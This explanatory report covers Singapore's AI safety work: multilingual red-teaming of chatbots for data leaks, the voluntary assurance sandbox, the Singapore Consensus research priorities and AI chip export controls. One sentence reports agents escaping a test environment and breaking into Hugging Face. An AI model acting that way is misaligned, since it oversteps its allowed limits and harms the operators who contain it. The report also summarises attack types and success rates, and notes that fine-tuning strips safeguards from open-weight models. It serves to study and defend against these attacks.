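| Changing the form of the text | 22% | 53% |
| Appealing to authority or social custom | 38% | 26% |
| Presenting the request as part of another task | 46% | 47% |

IMDA concludes that companies cannot rely on English safeguards when they launch in other languages. The figures support this, but the results varied by type of attack. Changing the form of the text worked more than twice as often in regional languages as in English, while appeals to authority or custom worked less often and the fourth type worked about equally often. IMDA's description of the English applications as able to identify attackers' intent effectively is generous, since attacks in English succeeded 48 per cent of the time.

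Weaknesses also varied from one regional language to another. Vietnamese participants finished their easy challenges within 30 minutes by exploiting gaps in how the application handled Vietnamese. Their Vietnamese prompts worked much less well on applications in other regional languages, such as Malay. A company that has tested its chatbot in Vietnamese therefore still has to test it in Malay.

These rates do not show how often ordinary chatbots leak data. The organisers had trained the attackers and built flaws into the applications, one of which had no meaningful safeguards. The applications also ran on only two models, Google's Gemma 3 and a Gemma-based version of AI Singapore's SEA-LION. IMDA assigned one model to each country, so differences between the Thai and Hindi results might partly reflect differences between the models.

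The same prompt sometimes produced a leak and sometimes a refusal, because language models choose their words partly at random, and this finding probably applies more widely. IMDA therefore advises developers to repeat each test many times and not to treat one refusal as proof of security.

### The case against voluntary testing

The state-run exercises produced unflattering numbers and published them. The sandbox works differently, and its rules limit what outsiders can learn from it.

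Companies decide whether to take part and which product to submit, so a firm that expects an embarrassing result can stay away. The organisers also prefer applications that will teach them something new. That is sensible for a programme meant to develop methods, but it means the 30 applications are not a fair sample of the market. They are also few compared with the number of firms using AI. IMDA found that 14.5 per cent of Singapore's small and medium-sized firms and 62.5 per cent of its larger ones used AI in 2024, according to AAP's *Building AI-Ready Enterprises*.

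Participants also control most of the information. Under the rules in the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, the results stay with the company and its tester unless a participant asks to share them with IMDA or other regulators. A company can also choose not to involve regulators. Participants must publish some details, such as the risks they considered, the tests they chose and the difficulties they had. A hospital could therefore explain how it tested a chatbot's advice on doses without saying how often the advice was wrong.

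A company that skips the sandbox faces no penalty. If a company takes part and its product does badly, the scheme does not require it to fix the product or delay its launch, although other laws may still make it liable for harm.

The testers have commercial interests. Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, distinguishes outside professionals working under contract from independent bodies such as universities. The sandbox relies on contracted professionals, and its rules offer them introductions to potential customers. A tester who hopes for repeat business has some reason to be lenient. Accreditation shows that a firm is competent but doesn't remove that incentive.

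### The case for starting without a law

Supporters can reply that companies take part because the results are confidential. A bank is more likely to let outsiders attack its chatbot if the results will not reach its regulator or the newspapers. Without confidentiality there might be no case studies, and other firms would have less to learn from. This is plausible, but 30 applications is modest uptake for a scheme that requires so little of participants.

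Guidance is also quicker to produce than law. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). By mid-October, IMDA had consulted more than 20 companies and published its guide to testing agents. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, has argued for acting before problems occur instead of regulating afterwards, according to Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI*. But a voluntary guide, however quickly it is produced, does nothing about the firms that ignore it.

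The most persuasive reply is that nobody yet knows how to write a good testing law. If two state institutes can give the same model 48 and 33 per cent on the same tasks, whether it met a legal pass mark of 40 would depend on who ran the test. Testers are also scarce. The AI Verify Foundation describes the supply of specialist testing services as "nascent" and has accredited only five firms. Requiring every company to hire a tester would cause long waits or bring in poor testers. It makes sense to train testers and agree on methods first. Teo has presented accreditation as a way to set standards and build confidence in testers, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026).

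But that is an argument against a legal pass mark, and a government could require much less. It could make hospitals and banks test their riskiest applications and show the results to a regulator, without setting a minimum score. Regulators would then see the failures as well as the methods, which would help them set a standard later. Singapore's scheme lets them observe some tests, but only if the company agrees.

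### Has testing changed any products?

Testing is most useful when it leads a company to fix, delay or drop a product. The best evidence that this happens comes from the testing industry. Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* describes case studies from public administration, public safety and legal services, some of them connected with the pilot. The tests reportedly led to clearer decisions about deployment and identified specific improvements that systems needed before use. However, Resaro sells such tests and took part in the pilot.

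No independent study appears to show that any company in the pilot or sandbox changed a product because of its test results. Some may well have done so, since a firm that pays for a test has good reason to fix the problems it finds. The confidentiality rules make this hard to check, because an outsider would need the scores from before and after the fix.

The effect of testing on Singapore's own guidance is easier to trace. The first Starter Kit grew out of the pilot, and AsiaOne reports that the guide to testing agents draws on the sandbox and the AI Safety Institute's work.

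## What is the Singapore Consensus, and who agreed to it?

The Singapore Consensus lists priorities for AI safety research. They are basic questions of the kind that Singapore's tests have left open, such as how two testers can get the same result from the same model. Its two editions followed meetings in April 2025 and May 2026. The contributors include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Tsinghua University and, in the second edition, Huawei. They agreed that certain research is worth doing, but they did not commit their employers or governments to doing it.

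### How the first edition came about

Singapore held its first Conference on AI in December 2023, where participants drew up 12 questions about the future of the technology. The second conference, on 26 April 2025, was meant to turn such questions into a research plan. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, Teo (2025) said that Singapore was also hosting some 8,500 participants in the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning conference. Many of the researchers the organisers wanted were therefore probably already in town.

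A planning committee of eight academics prepared a draft before the meeting. Three worked at American universities, two at Mila (an AI institute in Quebec), two at Tsinghua University in Beijing (Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin), and one at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The committee built on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 33 governments. It also drew on 13 other research agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and the US standards agency NIST.

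More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed the draft at the meeting, and the writers revised it over several rounds of comments. Two of the five writing coordinators came from IMDA. The finished text was online by 8 May, the date on the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), so the writers had less than two weeks after the meeting to revise it in response to comments.

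Contributors to the *Singapore Consensus* (2025) gave their views as individuals, and according to a note beside their names, their organisations may not share those views. An OpenAI researcher's name on the list, for example, does not mean that OpenAI endorses the text. "Consensus" here means that the writers looked for points of broad agreement and adjusted the wording until few people objected. The account of the drafting does not mention a vote.

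### Three kinds of research

The 2025 edition groups research by the stage at which it would help. Risk assessment informs the decision to build or release a system, development makes the system itself safer, and control deals with a system already in use. The groups overlap. For example, a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons counts as development if it is part of the system and as control if someone adds it from outside.

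Risk assessment means estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. One open problem is how outsiders can examine a model thoroughly without learning its developer's secrets. Ideally, the evaluator would never see the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and the developer would never see the test questions. This would protect the developer against theft and stop it from preparing the model for the test. The contributors think secure arrangements are possible, but someone still has to build them and work out how much access each kind of test needs. The Singaporean and Korean institutes that tested agents for data leaks had only API access.

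Development covers the training and design of a system. One hard problem is preserving safeguards in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A developer can train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can train it further until it complies. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, a few dozen steps of extra training were often enough to undo the best safeguards of the time. By 2026 the best methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge withstood several hundred steps, still very few for a determined attacker. Filtering the data before training looks more promising. In one experiment, removing text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to extra training as adding safeguards later did.

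Control means watching a system in use and stepping in when it goes wrong. Even shutting a system down can be difficult. It may be running on many computers at once, or it may be driving a car, in which case engineers need a safe way to hand the task to a backup.

### What changed in 2026

The second meeting took place from 17 to 19 May 2026. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* attributes the update to more capable models, the expected spread of agents, and an increase in scams, cyberattacks and sexual content made with AI. The new edition has a section on systems of several interacting agents, which Teo had expected to come up when she spoke three months earlier (*Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*). The edition credits more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, a figure that GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an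 AI-driven era* repeats.

The new edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing for failures and misuse that were not prevented. In the 2025 edition, this was a short subsection of the area on control. It now includes ways to share reports of serious incidents, patch software faster and identify which agent did what online. The new edition concludes from the growing number of incidents that prevention alone is not enough.

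Misuse gets much more attention, especially cyberattacks and fake sexual images of real people. Open-weight models do too, and the contributors put them 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is public, and users can strip out its safeguards. Another new concern is that developers increasingly use AI to check other AI, which makes it harder for people to know whether the checks work.

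A note for policymakers regroups the research into seven areas: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health, agents in the economy, open-weight models and loss of control. An official responsible for child safety, for example, can find the relevant research in one paragraph.

The 2026 edition also comes with a companion report on AI agents, which draws on the practices of leading developers and on rules and guidance from the United States, China, Singapore and the EU. It sets out ten principles:

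| Stage | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege, traceable identity, auditability |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment, adversarial resilience, multi-agent stability |
| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility, human oversight |

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access it needs, so an agent that books meetings cannot open payroll records. Legibility means people can follow what the agent is doing, and runtime assurance means checking it while it works. Some principles are easy to apply with existing tools, but others, particularly those for groups of agents, still depend on unfinished research.

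### Who is on the lists?

The table counts each named person once, including committee members, writers and, in 2026, the secretariat. It groups people by where the first organisation beside their name is mainly based, but counts Google DeepMind as American because its owner is. A few placements are debatable, but changing them would not alter the overall pattern.

| Counted by | Group | 2025 | 2026 |
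|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | People listed | 113 | 120 |
| Base | United States | 45 | 35 |
| Base | Singapore | 21 | 31 |
| Base | China | 15 | 22 |
| Base | Britain | 12 | 7 |
| Base | Canada | 8 | 3 |
| Base | Elsewhere, international or not stated | 12 | 22 |
| Type | University or research institute | 47 | 34 |
| Type | Non-profit | 25 | 42 |
| Type | Company | 19 | 20 |
| Type | Government or international body | 22 | 20 |
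| Type | Not stated | 0 | 4 |

The Chinese group grew and began to include people from companies. In 2025, eight of its 15 members came from Tsinghua, and the rest worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. No Chinese company took part that year. A year later, Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and the smaller firm RealAI had one person each. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers of open-weight models, is on neither year's list.

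Two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) also joined in 2026. CAICT is a think tank under China's industry ministry, so its staff are closer to the government than a Tsinghua professor is. No one is listed as affiliated with a Chinese ministry itself. Chinese institutions held five of the 14 seats on the committee that steers the text in 2026, up from two of eight in 2025.

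Western AI developers, by contrast, had fewer people on the second list than on the first. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI went from 11 people, four of them from Google DeepMind, to six, with none from xAI. The American companies are still involved, since the head of their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, joined the steering committee. But the two groups of companies are now almost equal in number, which makes the 2026 list better than the first at bringing competitors together.

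The most obvious gap is the US government, which has legal authority over most of the leading AI developers. No federal agency is on either list, including the institute for testing advanced AI, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The only American official listed in 2025 worked for New York City's technology office. Federal officials may have attended without contributing, but neither edition explains their absence from the lists.

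Other governments' institutes did take part. In 2025 Britain's sent three people, Japan's and Korea's two each, and France's and Singapore's one each. The EU's AI Office, which enforces rules as well as running tests, also sent one. In 2026 Britain and Japan were down to one person each, while Korea still had two and the AI Office one. Singapore's institute is no longer listed by name, although its host, Nanyang Technological University, is. India's IT ministry had a contributor for the first time. Canada's institute is on neither year's list, despite the country's prominent scientists.

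Non-profits overtook universities as the largest group in 2026. Many of them exist to reduce the risks of AI, and the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, had seven people on the list. Three of the seven writing coordinators worked for the institute or for Concordia AI. Their expertise is useful, but the agreement is less surprising when so many participants already wanted to reduce AI risks. People who think AI safety research is a distraction had little reason to take part.

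### Why would rivals share safety research?

Both editions describe some research as an "area of mutual interest". The *Singapore Consensus* defines this as work and information that it would be in developers' own interest to share widely. It compares AI companies to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on safety. Examples from the two editions include reports of serious incidents, thresholds for unacceptable risk, and filters that keep child abuse material out of training data. Filters are the easiest case because they are simple to share and no developer gains from having such material in its data.

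The idea comes from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which starts from the fact that rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. American and Chinese researchers also already write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries.

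Concern about AI safety extends beyond the West. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described China's top leaders as increasingly wary of catastrophic AI risks. Both the premier and the foreign minister had called for measures to prevent a loss of human control.

But cooperation can also backfire. Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways:

- It could make AI more powerful everywhere.
- It could help a rival catch up.
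- It could expose secrets.
- It could give a rival the chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software.

They then apply these risks to four kinds of work.

Verification means checking a claim that someone has already made, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. It rates well because methods for doing this do little to improve anyone's AI. Shared protocols also rate well because they mostly record what everyone already knows. But inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security, and governments have often used standards committees to favour their own companies.

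Infrastructure and evaluations are harder to share safely. A rival could borrow computing power for safety research and use it to train a dangerous model instead. A rival can also learn from evaluations how to get better performance from its own systems. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" is a useful testing technique, but it also improved performance on many tasks, and developers now build the instruction into some models. General testing tools and tests for bias or false statements carry much less risk than tests of a model's ability to attack computer networks. Bucknall and colleagues name Singapore's Project Moonshot as a general testing tool that probably exposes no sensitive information.

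The Consensus is a little more optimistic than this paper. Both editions cite the paper when they list "risk evaluations" among the promising areas for cooperation, although the paper rates evaluations as one of the two harder areas. The word "certain" before the list makes the claim defensible, but a reader could easily miss the difference. The two works are also not independent, since five of the paper's authors, including Bengio, contributed to the 2025 edition.

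The argument is also incomplete because Bucknall and colleagues studied the risks of cooperation and left the specific benefits of each area to others. Their paper can show that sharing something is fairly safe, but not that a company or state would gain by doing it. The 2026 edition seems to reflect this limit, since it now defines areas of mutual interest as work on which developers can collaborate with little downside. That definition is easier to defend but promises less, because a company that sees no harm in sharing its incident reports may still not share them.

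The comparison with aircraft makers is also imperfect. Governments require airlines and manufacturers to report accidents, but no authority can make American and Chinese AI developers report to each other. AI research also often reveals information of military value, while accident data reveals little. The *Singapore Consensus* suggests that a company or country might tell others when a new system could help criminals, but might withhold the methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities. That distinction is sensible, but a government that warns its rivals about a model's skill at cyberattacks still reveals that capability.

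Checks built into AI chips may be the hardest case. The 2026 edition counts them as an area of mutual interest because they could let one state verify another's compliance with an agreement without seeing its trade secrets. Both sides must trust the chip. China would have to accept that an American design contains no hidden flaw, while the United States restricts which chips China may buy. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and rewarding people who find bugs. This would help but might not persuade a suspicious government.

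Their paper also distinguishes coordination, which means recognising shared views and pursuing common goals separately, from collaboration, which means doing the work together. The Consensus is coordination, because American and Chinese contributors helped to write a list, but any work they then did on it was separate.

### What the Consensus leaves out

Both editions exclude research on AI policy and cover mainly general-purpose AI, so self-driving cars are out of scope. Neither edition creates duties, even for the laboratories that contributed. Neither includes a budget, an estimate of what the research would cost, or a plan for who should do which part.

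Leaving out policy probably made agreement possible. American and Chinese researchers can agree that a test is unreliable without agreeing on who should regulate AI. The omission also means that the text doesn't cover many of the subjects on which their governments differ most. For example, none of the seven policy areas in the 2026 edition deals with governments' own use of AI for surveillance or censorship.

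The second edition goes further into policy than its stated scope suggests. It notes that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and it calls for stronger incentives and accountability. It also argues that treating AI as a race between great powers serves no country's people. Many safety researchers would agree, but this is a political judgement rather than a finding about technical research.

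Published criticism of the Consensus seems scarce, perhaps because it requires so little of anyone. Its main weakness is its breadth. The 2025 edition ranges from better benchmarks to mathematical proofs of safety, without ranking them. The 2026 policy note picks out the most urgent directions, but it lists about 35 and acknowledges that contributors disagree about how to prioritise them. A funder with money for five projects would get little help choosing among them.

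A broad list is still useful. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore Conference on AI, presents the text as a way to demonstrate agreement and start conversations, and it does both. It also gives people from different countries common definitions for words such as "control" and "alignment", which researchers often use in incompatible ways, though it does not claim that its definitions are the best ones.

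### Has anyone acted on it?

Singapore's government has promoted the Consensus energetically. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) said the UN Development Programme was working with IMDA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, a local organisation, to connect the meeting with the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. At that dialogue, Teo cited the Consensus as part of Singapore's response to how little anyone knows about AI risks (*Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Intervention at the Global Dialogue*). These speeches brought the document to other governments' attention, but they do not show that any government changed its plans.

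IMDA officials also hope to use the Consensus in Southeast Asia. Their OECD article, *Strengthening global AI Safety*, describes the 2025 edition as a common language that could help the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations coordinate research and regulation. However, the 2025 list includes nobody from an organisation based in any member country other than Singapore.

Funding would be better evidence, and Teo welcomed "offers of funding" for research projects that the Consensus prioritises, but did not say who had made them or how much they were worth. *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years* (Lee, 2026) reports that Singapore is spending S$1 billion on public AI research between 2025 and 2030, but that is a general research budget, and the announcement does not link it to the Consensus.

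Funders elsewhere support similar work for their own reasons. Britain's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, which gave £27 million to 60 projects in eight countries (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business contributed. The Consensus calls for this kind of joint funding, but these backers come from one side of the rivalry. Leading AI developers and philanthropists also have an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. It dates from late 2023 (Frontier Model Forum, *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*), so the Consensus cannot have inspired it.

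The closest match is a call for research on the safety of interacting agents, which opened on 11 June 2026, about three weeks after the second meeting. Granted AI's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists the funders as Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Three of the five had people on the 2025 list. The funders had probably planned the joint programme before the meeting, since three weeks is a short time to set one up, though the meeting may have encouraged them.

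Developers described their safety practices for the companion report, so competitors and customers can now read about methods that companies might otherwise have kept private. It is harder to tell whether any laboratory has changed its research because of the Consensus. The clearest sign would be a grant or a joint project between American and Chinese laboratories explicitly attributed to the Consensus, and no such project appears to be public.

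## How do AI chips pass through Singapore, and whose law applies?

Singapore makes chips, hosts offices that pay for chips delivered elsewhere, and forwards AI servers to other countries. People often confuse these three businesses when they argue about chip smuggling. Singapore's factories mostly make ordinary chips, not the advanced AI chips that the United States restricts. Nvidia sends a large share of its invoices to offices in Singapore, the great majority for goods that never enter the country. Investigators worry most about the forwarding trade, and no public figure shows its size.

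American export controls apply to restricted servers wherever they go. Singapore does not enforce those controls, but it can prosecute a buyer who lies to a supplier about who will use the servers.

### What Singapore makes

Singapore produces one in ten of the world's chips and a fifth of the equipment for making them, according to Yamada's *Singapore is now a key player in the global chip industry* (2026). The country has 25 chip factories and another 12 plants that assemble and test chips for other companies. The industry employs more than 35,000 people and contributes close to 6 per cent of GDP. Its output grew from S$100 billion in 2020 to S$133 billion in 2024, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on value of locally produced high-end AI chips* (2026).

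Singapore specialises in "mature-node" chips, made with older manufacturing processes. They go into appliances, cars and industrial equipment, as Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told parliament on 18 February 2025 (*Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls*). AI data centres also need them to regulate voltage, manage cooling and connect hardware. But the processors that do the main AI calculations come mostly from the leading-edge factories of companies such as Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung.

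The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said in the same debate that Singapore's factories did not make the H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI. Tan therefore expected American controls to have little effect on what Singapore could make and export. Nobody has published an exact breakdown. When a member of parliament asked a year later for the value of high-end AI chips made locally, the ministry replied that companies do not disclose figures for individual products.

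### The billing puzzle

Singapore's part in the chip trade drew more scrutiny in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free AI tool good enough to alarm investors in American technology firms. Critics asked whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through Singapore. They pointed to Nvidia's accounts, in which Singapore provided 22 per cent of revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2024, second only to the United States.

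Nvidia replied that it sorted revenue by "bill to" and not "ship to" location, The Star (2025) reported. Many customers use offices in Singapore to buy products destined for the United States and other Western countries. Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry (2025) repeated this explanation in its *Press statement on whether DeepSeek gained access to US export-controlled chips*. For example, an American cloud company might buy chips through a Singapore subsidiary. Nvidia would send the bill to Singapore and the chips to a factory in Taiwan, and the finished servers might end up in Ohio.

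Tan told parliament that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, and that these went mainly to large companies and the government. Heijmans (2025), reporting for Bloomberg, dates that figure to the three months that ended in October 2024. It should not be applied to a whole year's revenue, although people often quote it without the date. For the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia put shipments to Singapore at less than 2 per cent of revenue.

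The table turns these shares into US dollars. It takes total revenue for the quarter from Nvidia (2025).

| | Quarter to October 2024 | Year to January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's total revenue | $35.1 billion | $130.5 billion |
| Billed to Singapore | $7.7 billion (22%) | $23.7 billion (18%) |
| Delivered to Singapore | Under $0.35 billion (under 1%) | Under $2.6 billion (under 2%) |
| Billed to Singapore, delivered elsewhere | At least $7.4 billion | At least $21.1 billion |

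In that quarter, less than $5 worth of Nvidia's goods arrived in Singapore for every $100 the company billed there. The two limits are compatible because they cover different periods and each is only an upper bound.

Nvidia's billing through Singapore also grew, from $2.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $6.8 billion the following year. By the year to January 2025 it had increased tenfold, while Nvidia's total revenue had risen almost fivefold. This growth followed the American controls of October 2022, which helps to explain the suspicion. It also coincided with a worldwide rush to build AI data centres, and large companies with purchasing offices in Singapore were among the biggest buyers.

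### Does the gap point to smuggling?

The $21.1 billion reflects the difference between two addresses on an order, not missing chips. Such differences are common when multinational companies centralise their purchasing. Jamus Lim, the opposition member who pressed ministers about it, described the practice as legitimate accounting. He was more concerned that such a conspicuous number invited American action against Singapore, and he asked whether the transshipment trade served the national interest. Balakrishnan answered that the figures were normal for a hub whose trade is three times its GDP (*Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng*).

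But the gap does not rule out diversion either. "Delivered elsewhere" describes only where Nvidia sent the goods, and a buyer can move them again. If an order were billed to Singapore but shipped directly to Malaysia, Singapore customs would have no shipment to inspect. Nvidia said it had no reason to think DeepSeek had obtained restricted products from Singapore, but that is weaker than a finding that DeepSeek had not.

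Nvidia's figures may also omit much of the relevant trade. When a reseller in Singapore buys servers from Dell or Supermicro, Nvidia's customer is the server maker. Nvidia may send the bill for the chips to Texas or Taiwan, and its accounts need not show the server's later arrival in Singapore. Tan referred to "products sold by Nvidia", which leaves it unclear whether his figure included chips inside other companies' servers.

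Even a tiny share of Nvidia's revenue represents a lot of computing power. One per cent of revenue for the quarter was about $350 million. If an eight-chip server costs $300,000, an illustrative figure, that sum would buy nearly 1,200 servers with more than 9,000 chips. Ministers said the goods delivered to Singapore were "mainly" for use there, which could be true even if a few hundred servers had later left the country.

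Company accounts therefore cannot settle the question. An investigator has to check, for each sale, whether the servers went to the user named to the supplier. Singapore's police did this in the cases that led to the first charges, later in February 2025.

### How Nvidia counts now

People still cite the 22 per cent figure in arguments about Singapore, but nobody can update it from Nvidia's current accounts. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia began to sort revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters, which removed Singapore's separate line. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) presents this method as a better picture of where its business comes from. The report also recalculates earlier years, so readers can compare the two methods for the same sales.

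| Revenue for the year to January 2025 | By billing address | By customer headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion | Not listed separately |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| All other countries | $7.9 billion | $4.4 billion (includes Singapore) |

This comparison supports the main part of Nvidia's explanation. Under the new method, customers based outside the United States, Taiwan and China account for only $4.4 billion. Even if all of that had been billed in Singapore, the other $19.3 billion billed there, more than four-fifths of Singapore's total, must have come from companies headquartered in the United States, Taiwan or China. The recalculation raised the United States' total the most, by $16.2 billion.

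China's total also rose, by $7.9 billion. Companies based in China were therefore buying a lot through addresses outside the country, some of which may have been in Singapore. This is a reason to look more closely, but it is far from proof of illegal sales. A Chinese company can put computers in a data centre abroad, and at the time Nvidia also sold chips designed to stay within the American limits. Nvidia's total revenue also includes graphics chips for gaming.

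The new method also gives little information about end users, because it records sales by the location of the customer's headquarters. If an American server maker sold servers to a Chinese company through a Singapore reseller, Nvidia would record the chips inside them as a sale to the United States. Nvidia estimated that 76 per cent of its data-centre revenue from customers based in Taiwan in the year to January 2026 was for end customers in the United States and Europe, but it published no similar estimate for Singapore.

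Nvidia's latest available quarterly accounts, for the three months to 26 July 2026, still have no line for Singapore. They report $1.3 billion in revenue from all customers based outside the United States, Taiwan and China, out of a total of $96.2 billion (Nvidia, 2026). Because these figures are sorted by where customers are based, they don't show that Singapore's part in the trade has collapsed.

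### One server's journey

Suppose a reseller in Singapore orders a server with eight restricted Nvidia chips from an American server maker in 2024. The reseller says its own data centre in Singapore will use the server, but it has already agreed to send it to a customer in Malaysia and has deliberately not asked what the customer wants it for. The table follows the server through the usual paperwork. Details vary by sale, and American makers also ship from factories in other countries.

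| Step | Document | What it declares | Law that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller places the order | Purchase order and end-user statement, given to the maker | Who will use the server, where and for what | US export controls on the sale; Singapore's criminal law on the reseller's statements |
| Server leaves the United States | Invoice and electronic export filing, with a US licence if the sale needs one | Goods, value, buyer and destination | US export controls |
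| Server arrives in Singapore | Import permit | Goods, value and importer | Singapore's customs and import laws |
| Server leaves for Malaysia | Export permit, plus a strategic goods permit if the server is on Singapore's control list | Goods, recipient and destination | Singapore's customs and strategic goods laws; US controls on re-export |
| Server arrives in Malaysia | Malaysian import declaration | Goods, value and importer | Malaysian customs law; US controls continue to apply |
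| Server leaves Malaysia | Malaysian export declaration and, since July 2025, a strategic trade permit | Goods, recipient and destination | Malaysian export law; US controls on re-export |

American law requires the seller to find out who its buyer is and what the buyer intends to do. In 2024 a seller could generally ship such a server to Singapore or Malaysia without a licence, unless the buyer belonged to a company based in China. The answers in the end-user statement could therefore decide whether the sale was legal. The seller also had to take warning signs seriously, such as a small trading firm with no data centre ordering hundreds of servers.

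The reseller gives the end-user statement to the maker and the export permit application to Singapore's customs service, so it can lie in one and tell the truth in the other. If the reseller correctly tells customs that it is sending an AI server to a named company in Malaysia, and the server needs no strategic goods permit, it has broken no Singapore export rule. But the two documents contradict each other, because it told the maker that the server would be in a Singapore data centre.

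On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that exports, transshipment and transit of high-performance AI chips from the United States would need a permit with immediate effect (The Star, *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips*, 2025). The ministry relied on a "catch-all" clause covering goods that are not on the country's control list. The clause requires traders to give at least 30 days' notice if they know or have reason to suspect that someone will misuse the goods. The law firm Baker McKenzie links the measure to concern that traders were using Malaysia to get around American restrictions. Malaysia's July 2026 notification to the World Trade Organization still listed the licensing requirement as in force (*Malaysia #11044 (v.1)*).

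The rule applies to chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it. A server that goes into a Malaysian data centre and stays there does not need the permit.

### Singapore's own export law

Singapore has controlled sensitive exports since January 2003 under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act. The Act's stated purpose is to control trade in strategic goods and in anything that could help build weapons of mass destruction or the missiles to deliver them (Singapore Statutes Online's *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002*). It applies to exports, goods passing through Singapore, electronic transfers of technology, and brokering (Singapore Customs' *Strategic Goods Control Overview*). Brokering means arranging a deal between other parties, so the law can reach some sales in which the goods never enter Singapore.

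The government publishes a list of controlled goods with technical specifications. One part covers military items, and the other covers "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The dual-use part combines items from four multilateral arrangements, as Singapore Customs' *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. These are the Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms and dual-use technology), the Australia Group (chemical and biological weapons), the Missile Technology Control Regime (missiles) and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (nuclear material). The latest list took effect on 1 December 2025 (Rajah & Tann's *Strategic Goods Control Legislation Amended to Update Control List* (2025)). Singapore also enforces UN Security Council sanctions.

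An exporter has to compare each product with Singapore's list. The multilateral lists include some very powerful computers, so some AI servers may well need a Singapore permit. The American limits on AI chips are separate rules with different thresholds and a different purpose, so a server can need an American licence for a particular buyer even when Singapore's list does not require a permit.

Singapore has a catch-all clause too. *Updates to Singapore's Strategic Trade Controls* (2024) says the clause covers only goods that the trader knows or suspects are for weapons of mass destruction, or that the authorities have said are for that purpose. It would not cover servers that a Chinese company wanted for training a commercial chatbot.

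A trader commits an offence under these laws by exporting listed goods without a permit, brokering them without permission, or giving false or misleading information. If the reseller in the example had told customs that the server was an ordinary office computer, Singapore could have prosecuted it for the false declaration without considering American law.

### Why Singapore does not enforce American controls

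Singapore's policy is to enforce multilateral export controls but not unilateral ones. Tan told parliament that the government had no legal obligation to enforce unilateral controls, but expected companies to take them into account where they applied. He said the government did not condone firms using their association with Singapore to evade another country's rules. K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, restated the policy in April 2026 and said Singapore would investigate only breaches of its own laws (*Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls*).

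The expectation is a little vague. In his prepared answer, Tan asked companies to "take into account" foreign controls, but in reply to a follow-up question he said they were expected to abide by them. The first wording is softer, because a company could take a rule into account and still break it if it thought the profit was worth the risk. That wording appears in the later statements and is the safer guide to the policy.

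In April 2025 the government set out its position for traders in Singapore Customs' *Joint Advisory* (2025). The law firm Reed Smith notes that the advisory followed Singapore's first enforcement actions over AI servers. Another law firm, Rajah & Tann, explains in *Singapore Issues Advisory on Export Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and AI Technologies* that a trader bringing goods to Singapore from "Country A" must comply with Country A's export rules as well as Singapore's import rules. This is sound advice, since Country A can punish the trader directly. The United States, for example, can fine a company, prosecute its staff if they come within reach, or put it on the Entity List.

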